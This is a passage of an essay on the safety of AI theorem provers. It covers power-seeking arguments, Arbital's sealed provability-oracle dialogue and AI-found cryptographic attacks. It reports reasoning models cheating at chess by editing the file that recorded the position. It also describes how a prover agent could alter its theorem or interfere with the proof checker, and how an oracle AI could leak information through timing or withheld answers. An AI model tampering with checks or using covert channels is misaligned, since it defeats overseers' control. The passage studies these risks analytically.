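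Turner and Tadepalli extended the argument beyond optimal policies in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022). The extended argument can apply to any system that pursues different outcomes when somebody changes a setting. A prover is easy to redirect, because a user only has to change the theorem. A large stock of general lemmas would be useful for many theorems, and Seed-Prover, on its heavy budget, collects thousands of them before it has any outline of a solution. This is a mathematical version of gathering resources, although Seed-Prover does it because ByteDance's engineers designed it to. The resources are true statements, and acquiring them takes nothing from anybody except processor time.

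*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* points out that instrumental convergence may hold only weakly, or may not apply to the goals that advanced AI is likely to have. "Prove this statement within this budget" is an example of a goal to which it barely applies. The argument for instrumental convergence extends beyond Lean only if the system can take actions that affect its own hardware or the people running it.

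### What lasts after a problem is solved

AlphaProof spent up to three days on a single problem in 2024 and kept training throughout. Carlsmith defines an episode by what training gives credit for, so a long run doesn't necessarily mean the system is pursuing a long-term goal. AlphaProof worked on a huge number of variants of the problem, and each attempt at one was an episode with its own reward. A tactic that made one variant harder to solve but helped with the target problem two days later would have earned no reward for that help.

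The variants did help with the target, but DeepMind's engineers chose this arrangement and made the long-term plan. The network only became better at proving statements similar to the target.

The new weights were probably temporary as well, and Seed-Prover's lemma pool holds only statements whose proofs Lean can check. In both cases, the lasting result is a proof. During main training, however, later versions of AlphaProof's network learned from stored examples of earlier versions' successful proofs. A system that planned across versions could try to influence its successors through those examples. Nothing suggests that AlphaProof did, and any such influence would have been limited because every example came from a proof that Lean had accepted.

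Carlsmith warns that training can produce longer-term goals even if it never rewards them, because a model might learn to value a result without a time limit. This is hard to rule out by looking at rewards alone. AlphaProof's input gives a further reason to doubt that it has such goals. The network reads only the current proof state, with no date, no record of earlier problems and no description of its own situation, so it has almost no information on which to base a goal about next week.

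By contrast, a general model used as a prover may have a prompt that describes the project, the user and the tools, and it may write notes that it reads again the next day. If its developers also trained it on long tasks in software or business, it may bring habits from that training to mathematics. The length of its proof attempts would then be weak evidence of how far ahead its goals extend.

### What a prover can run

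The idea of a "tool AI" comes largely from Holden Karnofsky, whom Branwen quotes at length. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would best achieve something. A tool then displays the result, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes and shows the best one to a driver, who may ignore it.

Before it outputs a proof, AlphaProof runs thousands of tactics to find out whether they work. This is harmless because a tactic normally changes only a proof state. Seed-Prover 1.5 runs Python programs for the same purpose, and what they can do depends on how they are restricted. If they have access to files or a network, they can have effects that last after the proof attempt ends.

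The clearest evidence that access matters comes from chess. Stockfish can only choose chess moves, so it does nothing if somebody sweeps the pieces off the board. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research gave language models a computer's command line and told them to beat a strong chess engine. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 often tried to cheat without any hint that they should, for example by editing the file that recorded the position. Two older-style models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so only after the researchers told them normal play would not work.

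By Yudkowsky and Soares's behavioural definition, Stockfish and o1-preview both wanted to win. Stockfish is far better at chess, but only the language model tampered with the game's files. To do that, it needed a way to change the files and enough general knowledge to think of changing them, but it didn't need to be better at chess.

Numina-Lean-Agent gives general models a set of tools, and similar agents can usually write files and run programs. Such an agent might alter the theorem it was given or interfere with the program that checks the proof. Comparator guards against altered theorems and some forms of interference with the checker, but it does not limit what the agent does to other files or over a network while it works. Restricting those actions requires ordinary computer security, such as an isolated machine with no internet connection.

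Veedrac's script shows why a model without such tools isn't necessarily safe. The model could only write text, but the user gave it access by running what it wrote. A Lean prover's user has less opportunity to make this mistake, since a proof isn't a set of instructions for doing anything outside mathematics. But Lean is also a programming language, and somebody who compiles an unfamiliar file from a general model is running code the model wrote.

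### The provability oracle

Yudkowsky considered a safe theorem prover well before AlphaProof existed, and doubted that it would be much use. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, which he wrote with others, is a conversation between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who keeps finding ways for it to do harm.

Alice puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link to Earth. Bob answers that the AI might influence the radio waves through the currents in its own circuits. She surrounds it with three layers of simulation. He replies that the AI could manipulate the people who receive its answers, and might learn a lot about them from its own code. She limits the answers to a few bits, and he notes that their timing also carries information. When she suggests asking which of two policies is better for the world, he asks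 how anybody could trust the reply.

Alice's last design only proves theorems. People choose the theorems in advance and state them in ZF, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics. The AI sends each proof to a verifier, which outputs 1 if the proof is correct and 0 otherwise. Thermite then destroys the verifier, so nobody reads the proof. Bob agrees that this "might actually work" but calls it useless.

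The design is safe because proofs that are hard to find are easy to check, so people can use an AI they don't trust. The same reasoning applies to Lean. Bostrom likewise lists questions of this kind as a possible use for an untrustworthy oracle. If the verifier is sound, the AI cannot get a false theorem accepted. It can still withhold a proof, so an output of 0 may mean either that it found no proof or that it withheld one. Given ten provable theorems, a hostile AI could produce any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of answers by choosing which ones to prove. Ten bits give it little scope for persuasion, but it can send more information with every question.

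A commenter on Arbital compares the oracle to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a set of conditions. Even if the solver answers each question with a single bit, reporting only whether a solution exists, the user can ask whether there is one that starts with 1, fix the first value based on the answer, and then ask about the second. After about as many questions as there are values, the user has the entire solution.

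When Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, Bob questions how useful the machine would be. He says the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works on AI safety, rarely knows exactly which theorem it needs, and that most of its work is thinking of the right statements. Bob estimates that if the institute had always had Alice's machine, some areas of mathematics would be decades ahead, but its own field would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month. Alice then offers to let the AI suggest theorems as well, but Bob objects that this would give it a rich channel for influencing how people design future AI.

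Real provers already have that channel, since people read their proofs and sometimes adopt their methods, as Melvyn Nathanson did with Aristotle's. DeepMind could run AlphaProof as Alice's oracle simply by deleting each proof and recording only whether the kernel accepted it. But mathematicians would then lose the explanation of why the theorem is true, which is most of what they value in a proof.

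### When the answer is the hazard

By the end of 2026, AI had advanced mathematics roughly as Alice hoped, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November. Kraus mentions that Sable, the fictional AI that takes over the world in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, can also solve the Riemann hypothesis by the end of its training. The real proof came without an AI takeover, which is evidence that this much mathematical ability does not by itself lead to one. This does not answer Bob's question of how such a proof would save the world.

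A comment in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* predicted that good theorem proving would be only "a hair's breadth away from full AGI", meaning AI with general human-level ability. AlphaProof is some evidence against this, because a small network with almost no knowledge of the world solved a problem that nearly all the 2024 contestants failed to solve. But the most important results of 2026 came from general models rather than narrow provers. If that continues, people will seldom use systems like AlphaProof for research, so their safety will matter less.

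Cryptography provides the most practical example. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. Claude Mythos Preview, a general model, found the attack with one researcher in 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves its key strength. Halving a key strength of 128 bits, for example, reduces an attacker's work from about 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

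Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery did more good than harm. The same result for a widely used scheme would have been dangerous even if the model had no hidden goal, long horizon or network access, because anyone who read the answer could have used it. This fits Veedrac's argument that a good enough answer can be hazardous without an agent behind it, although here the researcher had asked for an attack. Fortnow, who sees no agency in AI, also worries most about how people will use it. Bostrom argues that even an oracle that works as intended gives its operator great power.

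Alice's oracle would reduce this danger without removing it. A user who asks it to prove that a particular attack breaks a scheme must already have the attack, so the oracle only confirms that it works. If the theorem merely says that some efficient attack exists, an output of 1 doesn't reveal the method, but the scheme's designers would still learn that they should withdraw it, and attackers would learn that an attack is worth searching for. Claude supplied the attack itself, which an oracle limited to theorems chosen in advance could not have done.

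The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) said that the companies had restricted access to further weaknesses their models had found, and were adding safeguards to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser agreed that disclosure needs care, but argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) against slowing the research. Such discoveries may not stay in one country or a few laboratories, and if defenders don't know about a weakness, anyone else whose model finds it could exploit it.
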